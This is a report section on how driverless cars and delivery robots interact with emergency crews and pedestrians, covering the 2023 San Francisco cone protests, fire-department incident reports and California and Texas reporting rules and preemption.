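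Waymo launched its service in Dallas in February 2026, and in March the city's emergency officials were still working out how to deal with driverless cars. On 28 May a gas explosion at a Dallas apartment building killed three people, and Jonathan Banda, a county deputy constable, found an empty Waymo car sideways in a street that fire engines needed.

Banda repeatedly told the car to go forward and reached in and grabbed the steering wheel. After he reached a Waymo employee, more than 30 seconds passed before the employee reported a problem with the system. Banda offered to move the car himself, but the employee first wanted his agency and badge number. The encounter lasted about three and a half minutes, according to KERA News' *Oak Cliff apartment explosion first responder was blocked by a Waymo* (2026).

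Waymo denies that the car was in the way. It says the car was making a three-point turn to leave the area and had paused to let other traffic pass when Banda approached, and that the street stayed clear. In Fox 35 Orlando's *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, Banda recalls hearing sirens and says another engine was coming down the street with hoses just as the employee released the car to him. Both accounts could be true if the car left a gap wide enough for a car but too narrow for a fire engine.

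Waymo's version also implies that the car might have finished its turn if Banda had left it alone. He had no way of knowing that, and with a building on fire around the corner, he could not reasonably wait to find out. A light or message on the car showing that it was about to move might have made the call unnecessary.

### Perception, planning or control?

Tandon and colleagues try to identify which part of the driving system fails in encounters like these. They list eleven entries, drawn from news stories, city filings and an April 2024 California legislative hearing, and label each as a failure of perception, planning or control (turning a planned path into steering and braking). Seven entries have two labels. Control appears in seven entries, planning in six and perception in five, so the list gives no strong reason to blame one part over the others.

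The labels are also partly guesswork, because an outsider can see what a car did but not why. The survey classifies the stop on Nueces Street as a failure of perception and planning. If Waymo's account is right, the car had perceived both the blocked road and the ambulance, and only its planning failed. Settling this would require the company's logs. The "control" label is also broad enough to include a car that drove at night without headlights.

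Five of the eleven entries come from the one legislative hearing. Another describes a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire truck in Hollywood, and another summarizes repeated robotaxi stops without counting them. The survey doesn't describe how cases were found or chosen. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their list is a small sample, which they attribute to inconsistent incident reporting by companies and public agencies.

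The researchers behind the survey still hope its sample is representative, which seems unlikely. Journalists and city officials have good reason to write about a car that blocks an ambulance and almost none to write about one that pulls aside. The survey therefore helps explain how these failures happen, but we can't use it to determine how common they are or which kind is most common.

### How ready are the remedies?

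Some of the remedies in the survey are already in use. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange publishes machine-readable data on lane closures and detours. Its coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part, and it suits planned roadworks better than an unexpected event such as a shooting. For emergencies, California has since July 2026 given companies two minutes to direct their cars out of an area after officials send the order, according to the Los Angeles Times article *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under such a rule, Austin's dispatchers would have had to send the order within about six minutes of the first 911 call to clear Nueces Street in time.

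Gesture recognition is more advanced than the encounters in Austin might suggest. One system that Tandon and colleagues review identified traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. But its developers tested it under controlled conditions on a standard set of gestures. It is unclear how well such systems work in smoke or bad weather, or when the officer is partly hidden. A review by TÜV SÜD, a testing company, found that some commercial robotaxis can already respond to traffic police. Newer models that combine vision with language are better at using context, but still struggle to interpret pedestrians' gestures.

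The technology for following spoken commands is less mature. Researchers have built datasets that pair instructions such as "pull over at the curb" with road scenes, and trained models to plan a path from them. These models have mostly worked in simulation or in constrained settings, and they are usually designed for instructions that are clear and valid. Banda's "go forward" was clear enough to a person, but a car would still have to check that the way ahead was free and that it should obey the speaker.

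Remote driving would let a company employee move the car without waiting for the software to accept advice or for an officer to climb in. Some companies already drive cars this way on real roads, using a steering wheel, pedals and an all-round camera view. The main worries are video delays and lost connections, and a disaster that overloads the mobile network could cause both. Remote driving also wouldn't help a crew that can't get an employee to answer.

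Tandon and colleagues suggest that gesture recognition should estimate both what a gesture means and whether the person making it has authority. The planner could then decide when a human instruction should override the normal rules. Authority may be harder to estimate, since an officer may be in plain clothes and a prankster can buy a reflective vest. Software that ignores doubtful signals will sometimes ignore a real officer, but obeying every signal would let anyone on the street stop a car.

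## How do passers-by help, test and obstruct machines in public?

Most people who come across an autonomous machine in the street only want to get past it. Researchers who have filmed these encounters find that people usually move out of the machine's way, often so smoothly that the movement is easy to miss.

Much of this research concerns delivery robots, wheeled boxes about knee height that carry food and groceries along the pavement. They are slower and lighter than robotaxis, so touching them is less risky. But both can stop for no obvious reason, and people nearby have to guess what will happen next.

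### Making way

For *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2023) followed Starship Technologies robots through the English towns of Milton Keynes and Northampton. They recorded about 12 hours of video over three days and analyzed short clips moment by moment. In one ten-second clip, a restaurant worker repeatedly pulls a trolley out of a robot's path and waits for the robot to pass before setting down a traffic cone. In another, two pedestrians walking side by side drop into single file and squeeze past a lamppost.

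Pelikan and colleagues call it "accommodation work" when passers-by make way for a delivery robot, for example by stepping around it. Each instance takes only a few seconds, but the deliveries depend on it. Customers following an order on a phone see a robot crossing town by itself and don't see the people who let it through.

When people make way for the robots, the robots often don't accommodate them in turn. A window cleaner stopped work to make room for one, but it slowed down where a person would have hurried through. The cleaner told it to hurry up and gave it a little kick, which would look like abuse to anyone who had missed the previous few seconds. Another robot braked abruptly on some ground markings, and a pedestrian walking behind it almost tripped. We can't tell from twelve hours of video how common such moments are, but they support the researchers' warning that accommodation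 does not imply acceptance. A company therefore shouldn't assume that a pedestrian who steps aside is satisfied.

For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours in two Seoul districts where delivery robots had been running for at least 18 months. They walked alongside the robots and talked to more than 30 people who regularly shared the street with them, such as couriers and sanitation workers. Pedestrians typically stepped aside or slowed down while the robot kept its course. If someone was in the way, the robot honked or played a recording that said "Hello, I'm delivering, let me pass", but it went around dogs, boxes and other robots silently. One robot honked repeatedly at a leaflet distributor absorbed in a phone, but silently went around a barking dog.

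Cheon and Shin call this pattern "robot privilege". Their best evidence is the silent detours, which show that the robots could sometimes go around an obstacle but that the design relied on people to move instead. A human courier with a heavy trolley also asks people to move, but can see that someone is on crutches and wait. Cheon and Shin point out that the robots pass smoothly only if people are alert enough to notice them and quick enough to move, which suggests that the arrangement is hardest on people who are neither.

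People who work on the street learn the robots' routines. One delivery driver knew that two robots came by together at lunchtime and moved his cart aside for them. A building manager recognized test days by the young man walking behind the robot. Cheon and Shin found that company staff in casual clothes and face masks followed the robots, carrying controllers, and that the company expected them to stay out of customers' sight. Paid employees were therefore responsible for some of what looked like autonomy or help from passers-by.

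Making way for machines could also become a duty, in which case the software would influence how pedestrians behave. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) quotes a computer scientist at a self-driving car company who said "These systems educate people" and asked why the law should not follow the rules written for the cars, if those rules were good. Tennant and colleagues reply that twentieth-century governments imposed rules favoring cars on everyone else, often with little debate, and that the same could happen again.

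### Guessing what a stopped machine will do

In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), the computer scientist Barry Brown explains that people show their intentions in traffic by varying their speed, and that computers struggle with this kind of social interaction. A driver who slows down well before a junction, for example, may be offering to let someone else go first.

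Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied what happens when these signals fail in *The Halting Problem* (2023). They analyzed 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos, according to the University of Copenhagen (2023). The cars often stopped for no apparent reason, so other drivers couldn't tell whether the cars were yielding to them. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes how this can become a standoff. The self-driving car appears to wait for another driver, then starts to move just as that driver does, and both stop again.

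People tend to post videos of interesting events, so this collection can show how standoffs unfold but not how often they occur. It also shows that the other driver has to interpret the car before deciding what to do, which is unpaid work that is easy to overlook.

Brown and colleagues found similar trouble among pedestrians in six hours of video they recorded of robots mopping floors at a large European airport. When a robot halted suddenly, people nearby could halt too, unsure whether to go first or let it pass. The robots also missed things that most adults recognize without thinking, such as what a particular spot is for and which people belong together. Pedestrians generally avoid walking through the middle of a group, for instance. Brown and colleagues conclude that robots may be good enough to avoid collisions but not to fit smoothly into a public space. Most airport passengers are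 only passing through, so they have little chance to learn how a robot behaves the way Seoul's couriers did.

### Freeing a stuck robot

In December 2021, heavy snow in Tallinn, Estonia, left Starship's delivery robots spinning their wheels. In *With a Little Help of Humans* (2022), Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss studied the people who voluntarily helped the robots. Dobrosovestnova's doctoral thesis, *Inconsequential Encounters* (2025), gives a fuller account of the same study.

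Dobrosovestnova watched the streets for one to two hours a day on four days and saw people help a robot five times. Three times they freed a robot from snow, by clearing the snow with a foot or gently pushing the robot. One person moved an electric scooter out of a robot's way, and another pressed the button at a pedestrian crossing. Five acts of help in at most eight hours is a lot, but snow covered the streets on two of the four days. Dobrosovestnova did not count the people who walked past, and acknowledges that a lone observer taking notes will miss things.

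The study also collected 194 social media posts about the robots. Many were affectionate, and one person considered helping a moral duty. Others objected to "free labor" for the company, and someone wondered whether a robot's request for help came from a low-wage worker speaking through it. Estonian World's *Cops help a delivery robot cross the road in Tallinn* reports that local police stopped traffic for a robot struggling in the snow, remarked that no pedestrian had helped it, and urged the public to be humane towards robots.

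One post argued that helping the robots was the last thing people should do, because developers need to know about every bottleneck to fix it. The same problem arises when a passer-by clears a stalled robotaxi before anyone records the stall. Dobrosovestnova found that feedback from street encounters significantly informs how the developers redesign the robots, and that they aim to make the robots less dependent on human help. This makes it less likely that Starship was planning to rely on free labor, though a push from a stranger still helped the company complete that day's orders.

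Dobrosovestnova considers whether such help is work or care. It is work in that it contributes, however slightly, to a company's income. But people also help because they feel sorry for the robot or want to do something for their community, and calling this unpaid labor leaves out what it means to them. The thesis deliberately leaves the question open. Help can be both, since a kind act can also be worth money to someone else. Whether the service relies on such acts matters more for the operator's responsibilities than whether they count as work or care.

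### Should machines ask strangers for help?

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, think public robots should be designed to ask for help. Remote staff see the street only through cameras, but a person standing next to the machine can often see what is wrong and wipe a sensor or move an obstacle within seconds. These specialists consider bystanders the most capable problem-solvers available, so they want the machine to make polite requests and have simple controls that a helper can use. One version of the proposal adds voluntary training certificates and small rewards.

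*Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot that hesitated at a crime scene in September 2022, then drove under the police tape in front of bewildered onlookers. Any of them could have told it to stay out if it had been able to ask.

Yu and colleagues tested a discreet way for a robot to ask for help. They built a robot that looked like an ordinary delivery robot, labeled it "on delivery" and controlled it remotely without telling passers-by. Over nine days at three locations, they made it appear to get stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles, such as a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses on the robot then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the obstacle and a written request for help, and could reply by speaking.

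The researchers chose this peephole because passers-by have no obligation to help and participants in an earlier laboratory study had found spoken requests impolite. But most people walked past without paying the robot much attention. The team added a waving flagpole, which did not significantly increase engagement, and then a two-note beep. Their difficulty suggests that passers-by will often ignore a request if it is polite enough to let them. A company whose robot was blocked and late with a delivery would have good reason to make the next version more insistent.

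One objection to relying on passers-by for help is that it makes them part of the operator's workforce. Dobrosovestnova argues that designing a robot to seem needy, or turning help into a game, can be manipulative even if the helper enjoys it. Cheon and Shin argue more generally that delivery robots redistribute work rather than eliminate it. Yu and colleagues see bystander involvement as a way to solve operational problems and foster public acceptance. To a critic, this means the company gets both free work and better publicity from bystanders.

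Small rewards would partly address the complaint about free labor, but they would also confirm that helpers are doing the company's work. Advocates of such schemes acknowledge that the company would then have to settle who is liable if a helper gets hurt. Liability is a bigger problem for robotaxis because a helper might have to stand in traffic.

Asking passers-by for help seems fair if they can refuse without being worse off and the operator has another way to solve the problem. A robot blocking the pavement doesn't meet these conditions. A shopkeeper in Seoul told Cheon and Shin that when a parked bike is in the way, the robot sometimes waits until someone moves the bike. A wheelchair user stuck behind that robot is hardly free to refuse. Operators should therefore have staff who can clear a blockage promptly, and not rely on help from strangers.

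### Curiosity and testing

People also interfere with robots to see how the robots will react. In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova saw people stand in front of robots or nudge them, and a photographer pushed one slightly off its path while taking pictures. Dobrosovestnova's thesis reports no bullying beyond this. In England, Pelikan and colleagues filmed excited children blocking a robot while they inspected it. They also filmed a pedestrian pulling a robot's antenna.

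Each of these acts was minor, but a robot passes many curious people. One motorcycle courier in Seoul doubted that robot delivery could succeed commercially, partly because everyone pokes or taps the robot at least once. People who test a robot this way also learn that it will usually stop for them. Protesters and harassers have both relied on robotaxis to stop in the same way.

### The cone protests of 2023

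Pelikan has warned of more conflict where robots operate among people who have not chosen to have them there, according to Linköping University (2024). Such conflict had already occurred in San Francisco, where a group called Safe Street Rebel announced a "Week of Cone" in July 2023, in which its members stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on them. Urban@UW's *Armed with Traffic Cones, Protestors Are Immobilizing Driverless Cars* (2023) attributes dozens of such incidents to the group, which objected to the use of the city as a testing ground.

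The protesters timed the campaign to come before 13 July, when the California Public Utilities Commission was due to vote on whether Cruise and Waymo could expand. One organizer told NPR, in a report published by KQED, that the group liked the funny image of a common traffic cone disabling a car backed by billions of dollars. Another activist, quoted in KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis*, wanted regulators to "listen to the people who are actually affected by it".

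Pelikan and colleagues see these protests as an extreme result of forgetting the people who have to accommodate the machines. The activists did say they had been ignored, but they also objected to the cars themselves. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes the group as anti-car, and its members argued that robotaxis drew resources away from public transport, so a more considerate robotaxi might not have satisfied them.

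The commission postponed its vote to 10 August. Disconnect reported that Safe Street Rebel called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working". The campaign may have contributed, but the city's transportation authority had been objecting since January, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the campaign's effect. The commission approved the expansion in August.

The protests seem to have done the companies little harm. Cruise told Fortune (2023) that they had little impact on its fleet. A Mission Local reporter who spent a night with the group watched it stop a Waymo and a Cruise car in the middle of Steiner Street, and wrote that company crews could arrive within ten minutes. The two stationary cars were in the way of other road users, which was the kind of obstruction that residents had been complaining about.

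California's regulators acted against Cruise for reasons other than the cone protests. Days after the August approval, Cruise cars blocked emergency responders and froze at intersections, and one collided with a fire truck. Cruise then agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request. In October, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash. The California Assembly's account of these decisions doesn't mention the protests. Publicity from them may have made officials more willing to act, but there is no direct evidence of this.

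The protests do appear elsewhere in the same document, as an example of the immobilizations that companies must now report to the DMV. Companies have to report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, among other details. The required details listed in the document do not include whether someone stopped the car on purpose, so a future protest could look like a technical failure in the data.

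Besides its cone protest, Safe Street Rebel cataloged hundreds of near misses and blunders by Cruise and Waymo cars within a few months, KQED reports. Other residents reported incidents individually. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes one who saw driverless cars stop at a green light on Hyde Street while ambulances were trying to pass, and another who had lost count of the times they blocked intersections and bike lanes. These unpaid witnesses give regulators specific claims to check. But the cone protest drew millions of views online, according to KSL TV, and a list of traffic incidents would probably never have reached that many people.

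### Trapped passengers and damaged cars

In 2024 a San Francisco woman named Amina was riding alone in a Waymo car when it stopped at a red light. A man stood in front of it and asked for her phone number. He stepped away, then came back with another man, and they blocked the car for a few minutes while she shouted at them to go. The car still did not move after they left. Amina pressed the in-car support button, and staff checked on her as the car set off again, according to The Autopian's *Creepy Video Shows Men Block Waymo Driverless Taxi To Harass Woman Inside*.

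Waymo's staff offered to call the police, phoned Amina again later and gave her a free ride. That was a decent response to one customer, but it would not stop other cars from being trapped the same way. A human driver might have reversed, changed lanes or sounded the horn. Amina could do none of this because Waymo doesn't let passengers touch the controls. Getting out would have brought her closer to the men.

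The previous week, vandals had surrounded another Waymo car and covered it in graffiti while it stood still. Waymo told The Autopian that such events were "exceedingly rare" among the hundreds of thousands of trips it provided each month, but gave no count. It said it worked with law enforcement when they occurred. Even if the company is right, an average over all trips is a poor measure of the risk to a woman traveling alone at night.

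Unlike the cone protesters, the men who trapped Amina made no demand that a company or regulator could meet. The Autopian describes no change to Waymo's software after either incident, and a safe change would be hard to design. If cars edged forward when someone blocked them for too long, they would also endanger a person who had collapsed in the road or a police officer holding back traffic. A remote assistant who can see the scene could tell these cases apart and suggest a way out, if someone answers quickly.

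Amina was still enthusiastic about driverless cars and suggested that Waymo could avoid the Tenderloin, a poor neighborhood in central San Francisco, and parts of the nearby South of Market district. That might protect some passengers, but residents there would get worse service because of what a few people had done to the cars.

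## How were street incidents recorded, and what can the records show?

When a Cruise car held up Engine 12 in April 2022, San Francisco's fire department had no form for incidents with driverless cars. The engine's officer used the "Unusual Occurrence" report, an internal form that was little more than a blank page addressed to the chief of department. The officer wrote a numbered account of what had happened, and each superior who received it could add a comment before passing it on.

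### From a fire engine to the public record

On the night of 16 April 2023, Engine 5 was answering an alarm on Geary Boulevard, where it was supposed to supply water to the other crews. A Cruise car blocked its way and did not move. The alarm turned out to be false, and the crews at the scene improvised. The next day the officer described the incident in a few sentences and included the car's license number.

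The San Francisco Fire Department's log lists each step that followed. The report went up through the battalion to the division chief, who sent it back and asked the officer to take something out. The numbered points now jump from 4 to 6, so the officer presumably removed point 5. The edited version reached the department's senior officers by 20 April. One commented that the cars "must be taken off the road", and another suggested a formal letter asking the state to end the program.

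Mission Local (2023) published more than a dozen of the department's reports on 1 May. It had 55 by 8 August, two days before the state voted on expanding robotaxi service. By then, city officials were citing the reports to argue against expansion.

Crews wrote these accounts for their superiors, usually within a few days, so they are probably more candid than statements prepared for a hearing. Many include a dispatch number or a license plate, which would let a company check them against its data. But the department was not neutral, since by late April some of its senior officers wanted the cars gone.

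On a report dated 26 April, a senior officer wrote that many incidents were going unreported and that battalion chiefs would now make sure crews reported them, to give the company and the "powers that be" a more accurate picture. Several later reports cite emails that senior officers sent in May and June. Mission Local found that crews had written the vast majority of the 55 reports since May, and linked this to the companies' growing activity. The instruction to report more probably explains some of the increase too, but the reports alone can't show how much.

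### A form of its own

In June 2023 the department renamed the report "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". The new form had specific fields for details such as the company, the number of cars, their license plates, whether the crew had contacted the company and how long the company took to respond.

These fields should have made incidents easier to compare, but crews often left them blank or understood them differently. On 2 July a Waymo car lurched towards a firefighter who was holding back traffic for Truck 3. The encounter lasted three or four minutes, but the officer gave the company's response time as "1 Day", apparently because a Waymo representative phoned the station the next afternoon.

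Crews also had trouble with the paperwork. In June, Engine 18 backed into a parked car, and its officer blamed a Cruise car for distracting one of the crew's spotters. The officer had to correct the report's grammar, then file it again on the new form. Another officer apologized for reporting an incident six days late after forgetting about it while dealing with a building alarm and a broken sprinkler. Other crews probably forgot and never filed a report.

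Reports also came disproportionately from a few crews. Truck 3 accounts for at least eight of the incidents in a file that runs to 21 August 2023. It is one of the busiest fire trucks in the country, so its crew may have encountered more robotaxis than others did. Its officers may also have been more willing to report incidents.

### What does each number count?

The 55 reports describe fewer than 55 blocked emergencies. Two officers separately reported the same Cruise car driving through a hose drill during a training exercise, and several reports concern trucks that were returning to their stations. In one case, the Cruise car in the way had a man in the driver's seat, who smiled and waved at the crew but didn't move.

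The city's larger figure, almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, comes from *CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), the slides that San Francisco officials showed state regulators on 7 August 2023. When asked how often Cruise and Waymo cars had stopped unexpectedly, the officials answered that San Francisco didn't know, but they gave this figure. Their chart is labeled "AV incidents", so some of the incidents may not have been stops.

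Nicholson and colleagues called the total "likely a fraction of actual incidents". Few people saw the late-night stops, and many who did would not call 911, as the county's transportation authority had warned that January. Nobody knew how large the fraction was. The true number would be about 1,200 if people had reported half of all incidents, and about 12,000 if they had reported one in 20.

Cruise and Waymo know when their cars stop, so they could have settled the matter. According to the city, neither disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or impeded first responders. In a request to exempt a new vehicle from safety standards, Cruise had given federal regulators figures on how often its staff had to retrieve a car and how quickly they responded, but those figures are blacked out in the public version. The city's own records showed stops lasting from minutes to hours.

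Over roughly the same period, Cruise and Waymo reported 169 crashes to the DMV, according to The Frisc, a San Francisco news site. The companies said they were at fault in 34 of them. Many incidents in the city's count presumably involved no crash, so they would not appear in the DMV's records.

### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's federal crash reporting rules require a company to act on information about a crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified it. By June 2026 the agency had received reports of 927 crashes involving autonomous vehicles in the previous 12 months. Since 2021 it had received 218 reports of crashes with injuries and two reports of deaths, according to the California Assembly.

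But NHTSA requires a report only when there is a crash. The car that blocked Engine 5 hit nothing, so the incident would not count, even if the alarm had been real and the fire had spread while the crew waited. The federal totals therefore can't show how often robotaxis delay emergency crews.

The public versions of crash reports can also leave out details. Government Technology reported that Tesla used to black out the descriptions of what happened. In May 2026, Tesla released full reports on 17 incidents, most of them at low speed, such as scraped curbs and clipped mirrors (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*).

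California's rules had different gaps. Before April 2026, the DMV required crash reports only for vehicles on testing permits, although companies with deployed fleets also filed them. The Frisc found it hard to tell what Waymo had to report. The public learned from social media and the news that a Waymo car had hit a dog in San Francisco, yet the company had reported hitting a raccoon and running over a vacuum cleaner.

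The California Public Utilities Commission, the state's other regulator, collected companies' counts of collisions, traffic citations, and pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb. But it later acknowledged that it did not require detailed information about cars that had "stopped and are not moving when they should be", so a company did not have to describe a car that blocked the whole street.

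In a 2023 ruling, a commissioner at the California Public Utilities Commission described reports of driverless cars blocking traffic and impeding first responders as "anecdotal" and noted that none of the incidents had led to injuries, but opened a process to collect better data. The City and County of San Francisco welcomed this and argued that existing rules left "large gaps" in knowledge about the cars' good and bad effects.

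The commission approved Waymo's expansion before filling those gaps. In its request for a new hearing, the City and County of San Francisco objected that the approval did not require Waymo to report anything about street interference. Officials had called the city's evidence anecdotal, but only the companies could supply more systematic evidence, and the commission had not yet required them to.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* eventually changed this. From November 2024, companies had to report "stoppage events", in which a car gets stuck during operations, and submit detailed reports on other incidents (California Public Utilities Commission, 2024).

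### The companies' objections

Industry groups argue that raw crash counts mislead. In a letter to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and autonomous vehicle developers, complains that federal crash data do not account for the number of vehicles or the miles they drive. A growing fleet could therefore report more crashes each year while becoming safer per mile. The alliance also objects to the cost of reviewing every possible crash and wants to exempt crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage.

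The objection about mileage is sound, and it applies even more strongly to the fire department's reports, which have no denominator. Nicholson and colleagues noted that Engine 3 alone answers about 9,100 calls a year. Crews filed about 50 written reports in the first seven months of 2023. Even if they had failed to report most incidents, the total would be a tiny share of the whole department's calls.

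The reports also cover only trouble with robotaxis, so they can't show whether robotaxis obstruct crews more often than human drivers, who also double-park, panic at sirens and block fire engines. Some officers did compare the two at the scene. On 11 June 2023, Truck 3's officer noted that human drivers in the neighboring lanes had stopped before an intersection while a Cruise car drove into it. This comparison is useful because every driver faced the same truck at the same moment.

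A report can also overstate the harm a stopped car caused. In August 2023, an ambulance crew filed two reports blaming stopped Cruise cars for delaying the transport of a badly injured pedestrian, who died soon after reaching the hospital. The crew wrote in both reports that the delay contributed to the outcome, but didn't give its length in either. A police car was also in the ambulance's way, and a supervisor was still trying to find out how long the Cruise cars had been there. The reports are good evidence that the cars obstructed the ambulance, but they don't establish that the patient would have lived without the delay.

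Despite these limits, the reports can still be reliable about what crews saw. When the city and the companies reviewed a sample of incidents together, both companies cited errors by their own remote staff, according to Nicholson and colleagues. A few dozen such accounts can show that a type of failure happens and how it happens, but not how often.

The alliance proposes creating a single national data collection and barring states and cities from imposing separate reporting requirements. This would reduce duplication, but it would also remove the only rules that require companies to report stops without a crash, unless the national system covered them too.

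### California's immobilization reports

In April 2026 the California DMV replaced its reports of "disengagements", in which a test driver or the system switched off autonomous mode, with several new kinds of data. One is a report of vehicle immobilizations, in which a car stays stuck in a traffic lane until a person moves it. The DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* sets out what a company must enter for each immobilization.

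| Field | What the company enters | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Date, time and vehicle number | When the car stopped and which car it was | Stops at night that nobody reported |
| Latitude and longitude | The location, to within about 11 meters | Vague or missing locations |
| Speed limit | The limit on that road | Little information about the danger to other traffic |
| Length | Minutes until a person drove the car | Durations that companies kept confidential |
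| Efforts before manual intervention | Driving software, remote assistance or other | No public account of what the company tried first |
| Action that removed the car | For example, a first responder drove it or a truck towed it | Unrecorded work by outsiders |
| Special circumstances | Whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or station, interfered with an emergency, stood on rail tracks or was one of several stuck together | No company counts of obstructed responders |
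| Narrative | A short description, required if none of the listed circumstances applies | Events that fit no category |

The biggest change is that incidents no longer need a witness to be recorded. If a car gets stuck on an empty street at 3 am, the company has to report it. Companies must also report the miles their vehicles travel, so regulators can calculate immobilizations per mile and answer the industry's main objection to raw counts.

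The field for how the car was removed could show how often companies rely on public employees, such as police officers and firefighters, to drive stuck cars away.

However, the definition leaves out many of the stops that annoyed San Francisco's crews. In July 2023 a Cruise car stood beside a fire engine for about 30 minutes while a firefighter worked around it, and then the car drove away. If no person drove it, remotely or otherwise, the stop would not meet the definition. Most of Waymo's stops during the December 2025 blackout would not meet it either, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves.

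Remote assistance makes the boundary less clear. The template lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways to remove a car, although the definition requires a human driver at the scene or a remote driver. Companies that interpret this differently could report very different totals for similar performance. The Public Utilities Commission's broader term, "stoppage event", should capture more of these cases, but because the two agencies use different definitions, their counts will be easy to confuse.

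The new reports cover only immobilized vehicles, so they also leave out a robotaxi that drives over a hose or through caution tape and keeps moving. Only the company fills in the form, which has no field for a dispatch number or the crew's account of what happened. A fire department that continued to keep its own reports could still match them to the company's by time and place, if it could see the company's data.

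The California Legislature's *AB3061*, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have let members of the public and public agencies with direct evidence of an incident submit their own reports to the state.

Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies that test driverless cars report immobilizations monthly, starting in August 2026, and companies with deployed fleets report quarterly, with the first reports due by 30 September. By early December the DMV did not appear to have published any of these reports. The nearest available figure is Hubbard's count of stops in which Waymo's remote team helped a car. It includes stops that ended as soon as an assistant replied, so it is a poor measure of how often a car blocked a lane until someone came to move it.

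### Austin's public log

Austin has kept its own log since 2023, and anyone can read it online. Residents report problems by calling 311, the city's non-emergency number, and city departments add incidents their staff encounter. According to the City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* page, staff update the log every Monday. San Francisco's fire reports, by contrast, reached most readers through a news site.

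The log held 230 issues by March 2026, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police officers' directions, according to The Texas Tribune. Residents have also complained about cars idling on their streets all night (Axios, *Austin residents and first responders report issues with robotaxis*, 2024). Because the log combines such different issues, its total can't be compared directly with San Francisco's 55 fire reports or its 600 incidents.

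The City of Austin warns that it does not validate the reports and that the log may miss incidents. The log leaves out incidents that people post only on social media, even if thousands of people see the posts.

Busy days stand out in both cities' records. Austin police reported three incidents with Waymo cars on 19 October 2024, when the city hosted a Formula 1 weekend and a major football game, and one of the cars drove past security near the stadium. In San Francisco, fire department reports peaked on 21 March 2023, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees. Driverless cars have trouble with closed streets and hand signals, so they may well have performed worse on those days. But more officials were also in the streets to notice them, and the records don't show how much each factor contributed.

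Austin's staff pass the reports on to the companies. KVUE reported that when the log began, Jen Weaver, a member of the city's Downtown Commission, appreciated the city's effort but wanted the companies to do more. Other officials were also unhappy that city workers would be doing the companies' work. The city has few other uses for the reports because Texas law bars it from regulating the cars.

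## What power do cities have over vehicles that a state has licensed?

Austin can log robotaxis' mistakes. It can't fine the operator, cap the fleet or set its own rules for driverless cars, because Texas lawmakers reserved those decisions for the state in 2017. This is called preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from regulating something.

A state legislature can preempt cities by explicitly barring them from regulating a subject, as in Texas, or by giving a state agency authority over it and leaving cities little to decide. California has relied largely on the second method for robotaxis. In 2023 the Los Angeles Department of Transportation asked the California Public Utilities Commission to declare that cities could issue their own permits and decide how many robotaxis operated and where. The commission replied in *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) that state law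 gave it authority over passenger carriers and that it would not delegate that authority. It added that cities could still enforce the state's traffic code and their own ordinances.

California cities had limited power to ticket driverless cars. Under state law, a ticket for a moving violation is a type of arrest, and the driver goes free by signing a promise to appear in court. The City and County of San Francisco pointed out in *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (2023) that a car with no driver has nobody to sign. Police could leave a parking ticket under the car's windshield wiper, but they could not ticket it for driving over a fire hose, even if an officer saw it happen. A 2024 state law has since created a substitute for the moving violation ticket, called a notice of noncompliance.

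### San Francisco's protest

On 9 November 2022, the DMV approved driverless Waymo cars for all of San Francisco, at all hours, with no limit on their number. A month later, Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge fares through an advice letter, a simplified procedure in which staff check a request against rules the commission has already adopted. The relevant rules, from 2020, required a DMV permit and a plan for keeping passengers safe, but set no standard for how well the cars had to perform on the street.

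In January, the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (SFMTA), which runs the city's buses and trains, objected in its *Protest of Waymo LLC Tier 3 Advice Letter (0001)* (2023). The county transportation authority and the mayor's disability office joined the protest. The agencies wanted the commission to keep driverless cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in fixed steps. Before each expansion, the public would have at least 30 days to review new data on whether the cars were ready. The agencies acknowledged that most of the blockages they had documented involved other companies' cars, but they couldn't tell whether this was because Waymo's cars drove better or just drove less.

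Commission staff decided that the letter was not a valid protest. Under the commission's rules, a protest can't reopen an earlier order or rest only on policy objections. Staff therefore treated the letter as a comment, alongside 38 letters supporting Waymo. The supporters included groups for blind and disabled people, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, and a toy charity linked to San Francisco's firefighters' union.

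In May the staff published a draft that approved Waymo's request without changes. San Francisco objected that the draft set no conditions, even on matters that also worried the commission. By then firefighters had described 18 incidents in writing, and Waymo cars had driven into construction zones where city employees were working. Commenting on a similar draft for Cruise, the city welcomed the commission's plan to write new reporting rules but argued that approving either company before those rules existed was unreasonable.

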